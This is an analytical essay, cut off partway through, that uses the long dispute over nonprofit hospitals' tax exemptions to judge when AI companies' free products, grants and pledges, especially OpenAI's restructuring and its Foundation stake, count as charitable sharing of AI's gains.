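# What should count as charitable distribution of AI benefits

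## The hospital dispute and why it bears on AI

Companies that build AI, and charities linked to some of them, say they share its gains with the public, citing free or cheap products, usage credits for schools and nonprofits, training courses, grants and open data. Some of this is charity in the ordinary sense, but some is hard to tell from marketing. American nonprofit hospitals have long faced the same difficulty. The federal government exempts them from tax on the ground that they serve the public, and decades of dispute over which of their activities earn the exemption have produced a body of rules, accounts and court cases that does not yet exist for claims about sharing AI.

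In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan signed by its chief executive and its chief scientist. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that everyone should be able to use as much AI as they need, and that one of the company's three main goals is to give every person on Earth "a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do). Under this plan, the public would benefit by using the company's product. The plan mentions affordable access but does not promise free access, though OpenAI already gives away a basic version of ChatGPT.

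In Clinton, Maryland, a Baptist church and a hospital run by MedStar Health held a health day for older residents, where clinicians screened men for prostate cancer for free. The clinicians did not ask for insurance details, according to MedStar Health's *Senior Health and Wellness Day Offers Free Prostate Cancer Screenings*. *Free prostate screenings save lives in Prince George's County, Maryland*, also from MedStar Health, tells the story of a man whose wife, a MedStar health advocate, talked him into going to one of these free screenings. The doctor felt something, a biopsy confirmed cancer, and the man began radiation and hormone therapy and recovered.

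Both organisations offer the public something they also sell. A man whose free examination finds a tumour needs treatment, and hospitals charge for treatment. A person who comes to rely on a free chatbot may buy a subscription. Neither fact makes the gift worthless, but each gives the giver a reason of its own to be generous. In *Health Fairs/Screenings*, the Catholic Health Association, which represents Catholic hospitals, advises a hospital that screens rural workers at their workplaces to consider its purpose. If the hospital mainly wants referrals or goodwill from employers, the screening is marketing. It isn't marketing if the hospital is trying to catch illness that it has reason to expect among those workers, even though the worker gets the same test either way.

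### What a tax exemption gives a hospital

The federal tax code has no specific exemption for hospitals. A hospital has to qualify under section 501(c)(3), the provision for charities, schools and churches, by showing that it operates for a charitable purpose. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9504, the "Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act"* (2026), a paper by the congressional staff who analyse tax bills, describes the benefits of qualifying. The hospital generally pays no federal income tax on its surplus. Its donors can deduct their gifts, so the Treasury in effect pays part of each one. The hospital can also borrow cheaply through bonds that a state or local government issues on its behalf, because investors owe no federal tax on the interest and so accept a lower rate. If investors accept 4 percent on an exempt bond instead of 5 percent on a taxable one, a hospital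 that borrows $200 million saves $2 million a year.

States and localities usually add their own exemptions, which cover net income, real property and purchased goods, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group. A smaller federal benefit is exemption from the unemployment insurance tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) also describes a less obvious benefit for hospitals with large investments. They can keep those investments, pay for a new building with tax-exempt debt, and keep the difference between what the investments earn and what the debt costs. The service cites one academic estimate that all the federal, state and local benefits totaled $37.4 billion in 2021. Hospitals still owe tax on profits from businesses not substantially related to their charitable work, although interest,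 rent and royalties are mostly exempt.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traces the reasoning behind the tax exemption to a 1938 House report. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2020) explains that the government loses revenue but is spared spending it would otherwise have to make, and gains from the promotion of general welfare. The exemption is then one side of an exchange. The hospital dispute is almost entirely about what hospitals have to give in return, to whom, and whether anyone can tell if they have given it.

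### From free care to community benefit

The earliest American hospitals were plainly charitable, because few of their patients could pay. Bromberg notes in *The Charitable Hospital* (1970) that Philadelphia General Hospital grew out of an almshouse founded in 1713, and that most early hospitals were refuges for people with nowhere else to go. During the nineteenth century, hospitals began to admit the whole community and to fund free care for the poor with other patients' fees. By the middle of the twentieth century, patients' fees and insurance had largely replaced donations.

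The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, set out its first detailed test for charitable hospitals in *Rev. Rul. 56-185* (1956). A hospital had to operate "to the extent of its financial ability for those not able to pay". It could charge patients who had money, set earnings aside for better buildings, and count care sold below cost as charity. It could not turn away people who needed hospital care but could not pay for it. It also could not expect full payment from everybody and later call its unpaid bills charity, and hospitals and their critics have argued ever since over whether such bills should count. The hospital also had to be a nonprofit, open its facilities to qualified doctors generally, and keep its earnings from going to insiders.

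The ruling did not say how much free care "financial ability" required, and a low charity record did not by itself disqualify a hospital. But according to *The State of Charity Care in the United States*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, the IRS later stated in private letter rulings that a hospital giving free care to fewer than 5 percent of its patients would not qualify. Bromberg quotes a 1968 article that found a similar threshold in the cases, where hospitals lost below 5 percent and won at 6 to 8 percent.

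In 1965 Congress created two public insurance programs, Medicare for older people and Medicaid for people with low incomes. Millions of patients whom hospitals had treated for free now had insurance. Some scholars thought that free care would hardly be necessary by the 1970s, which was a problem for hospitals whose tax status depended on providing it. Hospitals lobbied for a broader test, and the American Hospital Association proposed that Congress add hospitals by name to section 501(c)(3). Congress did not add them, but the IRS changed the test.

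The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-545* (1969) describes two imaginary hospitals. Hospital A has 250 beds and a board of prominent local citizens. Any qualified doctor in the area can join its medical staff, space permitting. It runs a full-time emergency room and treats everyone who needs emergency care. For everything else, it ordinarily admits only patients who can pay, either themselves or through private insurance or a programme such as Medicare, and refers the rest to another hospital in the community that takes them. It usually ends the year with a surplus, which it spends on buildings, equipment, debt, patient care, training and research.

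Hospital B has 60 beds. Its former owners, five doctors, sold it at fair market value to a nonprofit they had formed. They sit on its board with their accountant and lawyer. They decide who may join the medical staff, and in five years they have admitted four other doctors. They rent offices in the building at below-market rates, and most of the patients are theirs. Few patients use the emergency room because the hospital has told local ambulance services to take emergencies elsewhere.

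The IRS held that A was exempt and B was not. From the contrast it drew the factors that now go by the name of the community benefit standard:

- an emergency room open to all, whatever their ability to pay
- a board drawn from the community
- a medical staff open to qualified doctors
- care for everyone able to pay, including through public insurance
- surpluses spent on facilities, equipment and patient care
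- surpluses spent on medical training, education and research

The IRS weighs all the circumstances, and no single factor decides a case. In the same ruling, it removed the 1956 requirement that hospitals treat patients free or below cost to qualify for exemption. Free care still counts in a hospital's favor, and the IRS today calls it a significant sign that the hospital benefits its community.

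Bromberg is the best source on what the agency wanted because he was a lawyer in its chief counsel's office at the time, though he wrote in his own name and plainly approved of the change. He thought the old test was outdated, because it pictured the hospital as an almshouse, and unworkable, because it demanded an undefined amount of free care. State courts deciding property tax cases had made the same complaint, and a Virginia court warned in 1960 that a test based on the percentage of free service would produce "chaotic uncertainty". Bromberg still thought that a hospital with paying patients had to serve a class of people wide enough for the community to benefit if it was to count as a charity. He suggested checking whether the emergency room was open to all and whether the hospital regularly refused Medicaid patients, which would be easier to apply than a quota.

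These tests were easier to apply, and over time nearly every hospital passed them. In 1986 Congress required hospitals with emergency rooms, including for-profit ones, to give emergency treatment regardless of ability to pay. The head of the IRS told Congress in 2005 that open medical staffs and the acceptance of Medicare and Medicaid patients had become common features of all hospitals. GAO concluded that a hospital could in theory keep its tax exemption by having these features while spending little or nothing on free care or other community benefits.

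This is the core of the critics' case, and the two imaginary hospitals help to explain it. The comparison distinguishes a public institution from a doctors' private club fairly well, but it can't distinguish a generous hospital from a mean one, because the IRS did not compare two community hospitals that gave different amounts. The *Texas Law Review* note points out that Hospital A would probably have failed the 1956 test, as it sends poor patients elsewhere for anything short of an emergency. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the 1969 standard sets no minimum share of spending or income. The 1956 duty was towards patients who could not pay, and the IRS and the courts worked out the minimum case by case. The 1969 ruling removed both the focus on those patients and the minimum. Critics sometimes overstate this change by speaking as if the earlier duty had been measurable.

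Welfare rights groups challenged the change in court. In 1974 a federal appeals court held in *Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization v. Simon* that the IRS had adopted a permissible meaning of "charitable". Two years later the Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the groups had no standing to sue, so it did not rule on the standard itself.

Hospitals defend the looseness as a virtue. Their representatives told GAO that needs differ from place to place, and that a remote rural hospital, the only one for hundreds of miles, may benefit its community most by existing. A tax adviser to the Catholic Health Association who used to work at the IRS gave a fuller defence in the association's magazine, *Health Progress*. In *Why the IRS Community Benefit Standard for Tax-Exempt Hospitals Has Endured* (2026), he argues that a spending threshold would miss benefits that nobody can price,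 and that the law of charity has always depended on circumstances. The rural example is strong, but the same standard covers a hospital in a city with six others, where the argument is much weaker. GAO asked Congress in 2020 to say which activities are enough, and Congress had not done so by April 2023, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2023).

### What Congress added in 2010

Congress returned to the subject in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which added four duties but did not change the definition of community benefit. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes these duties in detail.

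At least once every three years, each hospital must assess the community's health needs, with advice from people who represent the community, and adopt a strategy for meeting them. A hospital that misses an assessment owes a $50,000 tax. Each hospital must write and publicise a financial assistance policy that states who can get free or discounted care and how to apply. It may not bill patients who qualify more for emergency or necessary care than it generally bills people with insurance, so it may not charge them full list prices. Before it sues a patient, garnishes wages, sells the debt or reports it to a credit agency, it must make a reasonable effort to find out whether the patient qualifies for help. One accepted way is to tell the patient about the policy and wait at least 120 days after the first bill.

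These four duties are procedural. They matter to a patient with a bill, but a hospital can comply with all of them and still give away rather little, because it sets its own income limits for assistance and only has to explain why it leaves an identified need unmet.

The figures come from Schedule H, an attachment to the annual return that charities file, on which hospitals have reported their community benefit since about 2009. A background paper from the time, *Schedule H*, attributes the form to policymakers' doubts about whether hospitals were giving back as much as their exemptions were worth. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule H (Form 990)*, hospitals report what each activity costs them, minus the revenue it brings in. The IRS took the form's eight categories of benefit from the Catholic Health Association's framework, so the industry had a large influence on what the government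 would count.

The dispute continues. At the start of July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee voted along party lines to approve a bill that would require hospitals to publish how many applications for assistance they receive, grant and refuse (Devitt, 2026, *Tax-exempt hospitals — 'hedge funds with hospital beds' — face more scrutiny under bill*). Hospitals with high revenue would also have to disclose their advertising costs. The bill sets no minimum for how much assistance hospitals must give.

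### Where AI companies differ

AI developers and the organizations around them take several legal forms, which affect what the public can expect from them. A public charity, such as a nonprofit hospital, is a tax-exempt charity that the law does not class as a private foundation. It has no minimum annual payout. A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one source, must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year, and faces strict rules on dealings with insiders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. It has shareholders and pays tax. These forms can be combined. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

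The comparison with hospitals is weakest on tax exemption. A nonprofit hospital accepts an exemption and owes the public something for it. Most AI companies are taxable, and a taxable company that gives away a chatbot has no exemption to justify. The standard complaint against hospitals, that they give back less than they receive, does not clearly apply to it. If such a company owes the public a share of its gains, the obligation must have some other basis, such as a promise the company has made or a charity's part ownership of it.

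The rest of the hospital dispute applies better to AI. Whether a free screening is medicine or marketing does not depend on the hospital's tax status, since a for-profit hospital could hold the same event for the same reasons. Tax status is also a poor guide to generosity. The Congressional Research Service cites one study in which nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 on free and discounted care for every $100 of expenses and for-profit hospitals spent $3.80. Another study, which adjusted for size, location and teaching status, found no significant difference between them overall. An organisation may give much more or much less than it owes, so what a programme does and what its owner owes are separate questions.

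That leaves seven questions to ask about an AI programme, best taken in order. Does the giver owe the public anything, and on what ground? Does the free or cheap product reach people who would otherwise go without? Would the giver have done the same simply to win customers? What did the programme cost, net of any revenue? Is that enough, given what the giver owes? Who chose the programme, and whose needs did they ask about beforehand? Can an outsider check the answers, and is there some consequence if they are false?

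## Who owes a share of AI's gains, and on what ground

A nonprofit hospital owes the public something mainly because it pays no tax. An organisation that shares the gains from AI may owe something for the same reason. It may also owe something because it holds assets that people gave for a charitable purpose, has a charter that names a public benefit, or has simply made a promise. Some of these grounds are much easier to enforce than others. A state can go to court to protect a charity's assets, whereas a company can usually drop a pledge and face nothing worse than bad press.

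### Charitable assets: OpenAI before 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders pledged $1 billion, and the IRS recognised it as a charity the following year. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explains that a nonprofit's purpose is a binding commitment to the public. A charity needs a court's approval to use assets it already holds for a new purpose, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. Under a doctrine called *cy pres* (roughly, "as near as possible"), the court should agree only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It must then direct the assets to a purpose close to the old one. Attorneys general use the same body of law when a nonprofit hospital sells itself to a for-profit chain.

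OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Under the certificate, the nonprofit may support efforts to distribute the technology "and its associated benefits", and it will "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable". This wording is soft enough that a court would struggle to find in it a duty to give anyone a free chatbot, but the board could hardly argue that distribution is outside its remit.

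In 2019 the board concluded that donations would not pay for the research, and it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that cap belonged to the nonprofit. In the investment agreements, the company asked investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Chan Loui puts the amount raised on these terms at more than $20 billion.

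### The hospital ruling behind the capped-profit company

The 2019 arrangement relied on a rule the IRS had written for hospitals. A charity that goes into business with investors puts its tax exemption at risk, because the investors want profit and a charity may not operate for private gain. Jones's *Public Benefit and Private Profit* traces the change in the agency's position to pressure from nonprofit hospitals, which needed capital and could increasingly get it only from private investors.

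The IRS answered in 1998, in Rev. Rul. 98-15, again by comparing two imaginary cases. In both, a nonprofit puts its hospital into a joint company with a for-profit partner. The first nonprofit chooses three of the joint company's five board members, and the founding documents put the community's health ahead of the owners' profits. That nonprofit keeps its tax exemption. The second chooses only half of the board, the documents set no such priority, and a subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital. That nonprofit loses its exemption.

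Jones dates the IRS's change of position to this ruling, which slightly oversimplifies the history. As he notes, the Tax Court had let a theatre charity raise money from limited partners in 1980, over the agency's objection. But the IRS set out the conditions for such partnerships when it ruled on hospitals, and OpenAI's 2019 structure met them on paper, since the nonprofit had control and the mission came before profit.

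Jones doubts that this meant much. He calculates that a cap of 100 times on Microsoft's $13 billion would have let it collect up to $1.3 trillion, a limit so high that he calls it theoretical. His point about control is better. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back after researchers with offers from Microsoft threatened to leave. OpenAI met the 1998 conditions, which concern who appoints the board and what the documents put first, but its board still could not keep Altman out.

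### What the charity gave up in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, saying investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and paid for work in health, education and science. As Chan Loui describes it, OpenAI argued that this changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose, since its share of the profits would still benefit humanity. She thinks the argument might work for a charity with a general purpose, but OpenAI's purpose was tied to overseeing how the company developed the technology. That purpose did not require OpenAI to be first to build AGI, so difficulty in raising money to stay ahead did not make it impracticable. Her argument seems the stronger one on the wording of the certificate.

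Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers still rejected the petition as a set of "serious misconceptions". The attorneys general eventually let a revised restructuring plan go ahead under conditions, but their agreements did not settle the *cy pres* question. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also challenging the restructuring in court.

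The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

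The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 shows net assets of $14 million, which plainly excludes the value of its control of the company. A year later, its shares and rights to shares were worth $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on the next return, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the cap. As a simplified example, suppose that investors had put in $20 billion, all with a cap of 100 times their investment. They would have received the first $2 trillion the company ever paid out, and the nonprofit would have received the rest. With 26 percent of the shares, the Foundation receives more than it would have under the cap if total payouts stay below about $2.7 trillion, and less if they go higher. It receives $260 billion instead of nothing if payouts total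 $1 trillion, and $1.3 trillion instead of $3 trillion if they total $5 trillion.

The real terms differ in several ways. OpenAI has not published the caps, and lower caps for some investors would bring the crossover point down. The nonprofit already had a small ordinary stake, reportedly about 2 percent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to further shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, calls the outcome a loss for the public unless the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the old rights. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. The coalition also worries that the warrant rewards the charity for speed. The simplified figures are consistent with the first complaint, since the Foundation got more money, sooner, in the moderate cases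 but gave up a good deal in the extreme one, the case people usually have in mind when they talk about sharing the gains from AI.

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware could intervene because OpenAI is incorporated there. As the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state. His conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The two sets largely overlap:

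- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or weaken the nonprofit's voting rights.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
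- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board, since the two boards were otherwise almost identical.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, services and access to models that it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

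California also gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state's attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Few hospitals face powers as specific as these, but the powers mostly protect control and safety. California set no minimum for grants, no timetable for spending and no terms for who gets ChatGPT or at what price. The agreement also omits the $25 billion that OpenAI promised for health and for protection against AI risks on the day of the restructuring. That leaves the general duty of the nonprofit's directors to pursue the mission on behalf of its public beneficiaries. The rule that puts the mission first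 covers only safety and security, so the company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns when they set prices.

OpenAI's binding purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and California required the company to keep that purpose. A change in OpenAI's published mission statement has therefore drawn more attention than it deserves on this question. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company had removed the statement's references to safety. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The change may well reveal something about the company's priorities.

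Someone who thinks the Foundation shares too little can complain to an attorney general but generally cannot sue. Enforcement therefore depends on two state attorneys general, and Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that regulators' depleted budgets would make it hard for them to act.

### Tax exemption and the public charity question

Only one of the two OpenAI organisations, the Foundation, is tax-exempt. The company's move to a corporation loosened the link between them under the 1998 hospital ruling. Tax law treats a partnership's business as the partners' own, so a charity in a partnership is responsible for how the venture runs. It normally treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders. The Foundation's exemption therefore depends mainly on what the Foundation does with its grants, staff and votes, and much less on how the company sells ChatGPT.

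How strict the exemption's requirements are depends on whether the Foundation is a public charity or a private foundation. The law presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it fits an exception. Hospitals, schools and churches qualify as public charities regardless of who funds them. Many other charities qualify by showing broad public support, usually measured over five years.

Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes it as one. Some commentators have suggested that it became a private foundation, and almost all of its wealth is indeed stock in one company. But the usual support tests count gifts, grants and investment income such as dividends, not a rise in the value of shares a charity already holds, so the size of the stake does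 not settle the question. Large dividends could be a bigger problem.

If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to follow the 5 percent payout rule. It would also be barred from nearly all deals with insiders, even at a fair price, whereas a public charity only has to avoid overpaying them. The rule on business holdings could matter most. A private foundation and its insiders together may normally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and the OpenAI Foundation alone owns about 26 percent. It might have to sell shares or restructure its voting rights, which would put at risk the control that the attorneys general's conditions depend on.

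Critics who want the payout rule should therefore be careful about asking for all the rules that come with it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports a comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation that controls a drug company but has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. Congress could require that kind of board and grantmaking directly. For now, the OpenAI Foundation, much like a hospital under the 1969 standard, has a duty to serve the public but no set amount it must spend.

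### Public benefit charters

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must consider profit, the company's stated public benefit, and the people the company affects. Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board decides how to weigh these. He also describes an annual report to the public, but Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The attorneys general require OpenAI's yearly public report.

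Enforcement is weaker still. Only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance, so the people the charter is supposed to benefit cannot. Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general in 2025 that a benefit corporation would not by default have an enforceable duty to put OpenAI's mission first.

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That would support a good deal of sharing, but it does not require the company to give away any products or profits. Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading examples of companies built to put the public interest before profit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law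 Review*, is much more pessimistic and argues that such governance tools have failed, and will keep failing, to stop companies drifting from their missions.

A company can also drop the public-benefit commitment in its charter. Musk's AI company xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the voting stock can normally make the same change. Such a charter is evidence of what a company set out to do, and it protects directors who choose to spend money on the public, but it creates only a weak duty to outsiders.

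### Pledges and the windfall clause

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge binds them morally but does not bind the company, and a general promise to give does not create a recipient who could sue for the money. Once a founder transfers shares to a charity, the gift is final and the law of charitable assets applies to it. The pledge is therefore best judged by how much the founders have already transferred.

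In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to make such promises binding in advance. Under their "windfall clause", an AI company would sign an enforceable contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an unprecedented share of the world's economic output. In a world economy of about $120 trillion, a threshold of 1 percent would be $1.2 trillion a year. Part of the appeal was that signing would cost a company almost nothing, since profits that large were unlikely.

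No leading AI developer has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap worked on a similar principle, but OpenAI removed it in 2025, as very large profits were becoming more likely. This is a reason to doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises once keeping them costs money.

More recent proposals use shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. Shares would pay the government in ordinary success as well as in an extreme windfall, but they would benefit American taxpayers, whereas OpenAI says it aims to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI had not clarified whether its shares would be new or would come from existing holders. If they all came from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity would bear the full cost of the company's gift, with its stake falling from 26 percent to 21 while Microsoft's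 stayed at 27.

The same critics see a smaller version of this problem in RAISE US, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company funds, while OpenAI's contribution came through its Foundation. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from company funds, the Foundation's charitable money saved OpenAI's shareholders an expense.

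### What a taxed company owes beyond its taxes

A taxed company with no charitable assets, benefit charter or pledge has no general legal duty to share its gains. Whether it has a moral duty to do so is debatable. Those who say it does can point out that AI companies trained their models on text that millions of people wrote and built on research that governments paid for. They can also point out that corporate tax goes to the governments able to collect it, which may not be the governments of countries where people lose work. Jones adds that the law sets only a minimum, and that a company can cause serious harm while meeting it. He gives the poor example of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which he says broke no criminal law but which pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020.

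On the other side, elected governments can raise taxes if they think companies pay too little, and unlike executives who choose causes, they answer to voters for how they spend the money. Users already gain whenever a product is worth more to them than its price. Some AI companies have also had no profits to share. Jones cites a report that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

The arguments for a duty to share AI's gains are serious, but they mostly support changing the tax system, perhaps across borders. They do not establish how much a particular company should give or to whom, so they are of little help in judging a particular programme. The sensible starting point is that a taxed company owes only what it has promised. When such a company deducts a gift to charity, however, the Treasury bears up to 21 cents of each dollar at the federal corporate rate, and the public can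 fairly ask what it got for its share. A free chatbot usually involves no such deduction, because the company has chosen to charge nothing, possibly for good commercial reasons. Jones observes that an ordinary business might have pursued the same wide distribution that OpenAI sought as a charity.

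## When a free or cheap product counts as charity

In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as charitable work. Its lawyers wrote that the company delivers on its mission through "freely available intelligence", and that more than 500 million people were already using the product. If a free chatbot is charity rather than ordinary business, the public has been getting a share of AI's gains since ChatGPT opened in 2022, and any grants add to that share. Otherwise, the public's share has to come from somewhere else, mainly from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company.

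### OpenAI's case for free access

The number of users is the most obvious point in OpenAI's favour, and it has more than doubled since the letter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts it at more than 1.2 billion people a week in October 2026. A hospital can help only the people who can get to it, but a chatbot can reach people who have a phone and a connection, including in countries where few could afford a subscription at American prices. There is some evidence that cheap technology helps poorer countries most. Slides by the economist Avinash Collis report that digitisation reduces inequality in welfare between countries, though they concern digital goods in general, not AI.

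The lawyers also explained in the letter that a charitable project would need profits because donations could not keep pace with the cost of computing. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not pay for computers and staff, richer companies with no charitable mission would overtake it and control the technology. On this view, investors and paying subscribers make the free version possible.

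Investors and employees also gain, and the law allows a charity's activity to benefit particular people or firms (private benefit) only when that benefit is incidental. The lawyers answered that OpenAI must offer staff a share of its success to attract them. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, where a nonprofit controls a company that earns money from the Firefox browser.

An activity can earn revenue and still be charitable. Nonprofit hospitals earn surpluses, and even the strict 1956 test let them charge patients who could pay. But revenue is not evidence that an activity is charitable, since every business needs revenue to keep its products on sale.

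### What free AI is worth to its users

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much users gain from AI chatbots. In March 2026, the researchers asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a payment, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They plotted the share of people who refused at each amount, and the area under that curve gave an average value of $124.50 for a month's access. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that is about $172 billion a year.

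By comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025, so American users alone gained about twelve times what the companies collected from consumers everywhere. A later survey reported in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the gain at $183 billion in July 2026. Since March, the number of users had grown, while the value each one placed on access had fallen slightly.

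These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people may answer differently when they really have to give something up. The distribution is also lopsided. The median was only about $11, so half of the users would have given up every AI chatbot for a month for roughly that amount or less, while 12 percent refused even $500. If each of those who refused were counted at exactly $500, they would account for $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. Regular users gain the most, and people who use AI at work also gain more. The value people reported was only weakly related to their income, which helps OpenAI's case a little because it suggests that the gains do not go mainly to the well-off.

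The more serious difficulty is that the survey asked about losing all AI tools at once. A quarter of the sample had a paid subscription, so part of the gain does not come from free products. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and the value of AI tools did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A user who lost one of these could mostly switch to another.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a company's free chatbot and each values it at $11 a month, or $11,000 in total. If the chatbot were unavailable, 800 of them could switch to a rival's free chatbot that they value at $10 a month, so they would lose only $1 each. The other 200 have no alternative and would lose the full $11. The company's chatbot therefore adds $3,000 of benefit a month, of which $2,200 goes to the 200 people with no alternative. The numbers are invented, but a free product adds less benefit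 than its total value to users wherever there are good substitutes.

The same study also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Almost all the rest went to other people, mostly without any charitable intent from the innovators. Successful products normally bring users large gains, so we can't infer from those gains that the supplier is acting as a charity.

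### Cheap drugs in Minneapolis

American courts have dealt with much the same problem in health care. In the 1970s Script Shoppes, a commercial pharmacy in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, agreed with an organisation of older residents to sell them prescription drugs at 10 percent below the lowest local price. The pharmacy lost a lot of money and closed in December 1976. The residents' organisation bought what was left and set up a nonprofit pharmacy, Federation Pharmacy Services, to replace it. The new pharmacy proposed to charge cardholders 5 percent less than the lowest price at local for-profit pharmacies. It applied for tax exemption as a charity that promoted health and relieved the financial distress of elderly and disabled people.

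The pharmacy lost in the U.S. Tax Court in *Fed'n Pharmacy Servs., Inc. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1979), and again on appeal in the Eighth Circuit in *Federation Pharmacy Services, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1980). The appeals court accepted that selling drugs may promote health, but held that this alone does not make the seller a charity. The pharmacy charged every customer and had not committed to sell to anyone below cost or to give drugs to people with no money. It planned to advertise but had no plan to raise donations, and it would compete with ordinary pharmacies. The court also remarked that banks and restaurants, too, give discounts to older people.

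The discount card was also a problem because the record did not show who could get one, and nobody had to prove financial need. The court therefore could not tell whether the discount relieved hardship or just gave some customers a better price.

The decision looks harsh, because older people on small incomes would have paid less for medicine. It was also fairly close, since four Tax Court judges would have granted the exemption and the appeals court could overturn the majority's finding only if it was clearly wrong. But the pharmacy could have avoided most of the trouble by promising some free or below-cost drugs to people who couldn't afford them.

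### A health insurer for a fifth of Utah

The second case involved a much larger organisation, Intermountain Health Care, a nonprofit hospital system in Utah that ran tax-exempt hospitals and three health insurers. The biggest insurer, Health Plans, covered 416,370 people in 1999, about a fifth of the state's population. It also covered roughly half of the people in Utah's Medicaid managed-care programme. The IRS nevertheless withdrew Health Plans' exemption that year and refused exemption to the other two insurers.

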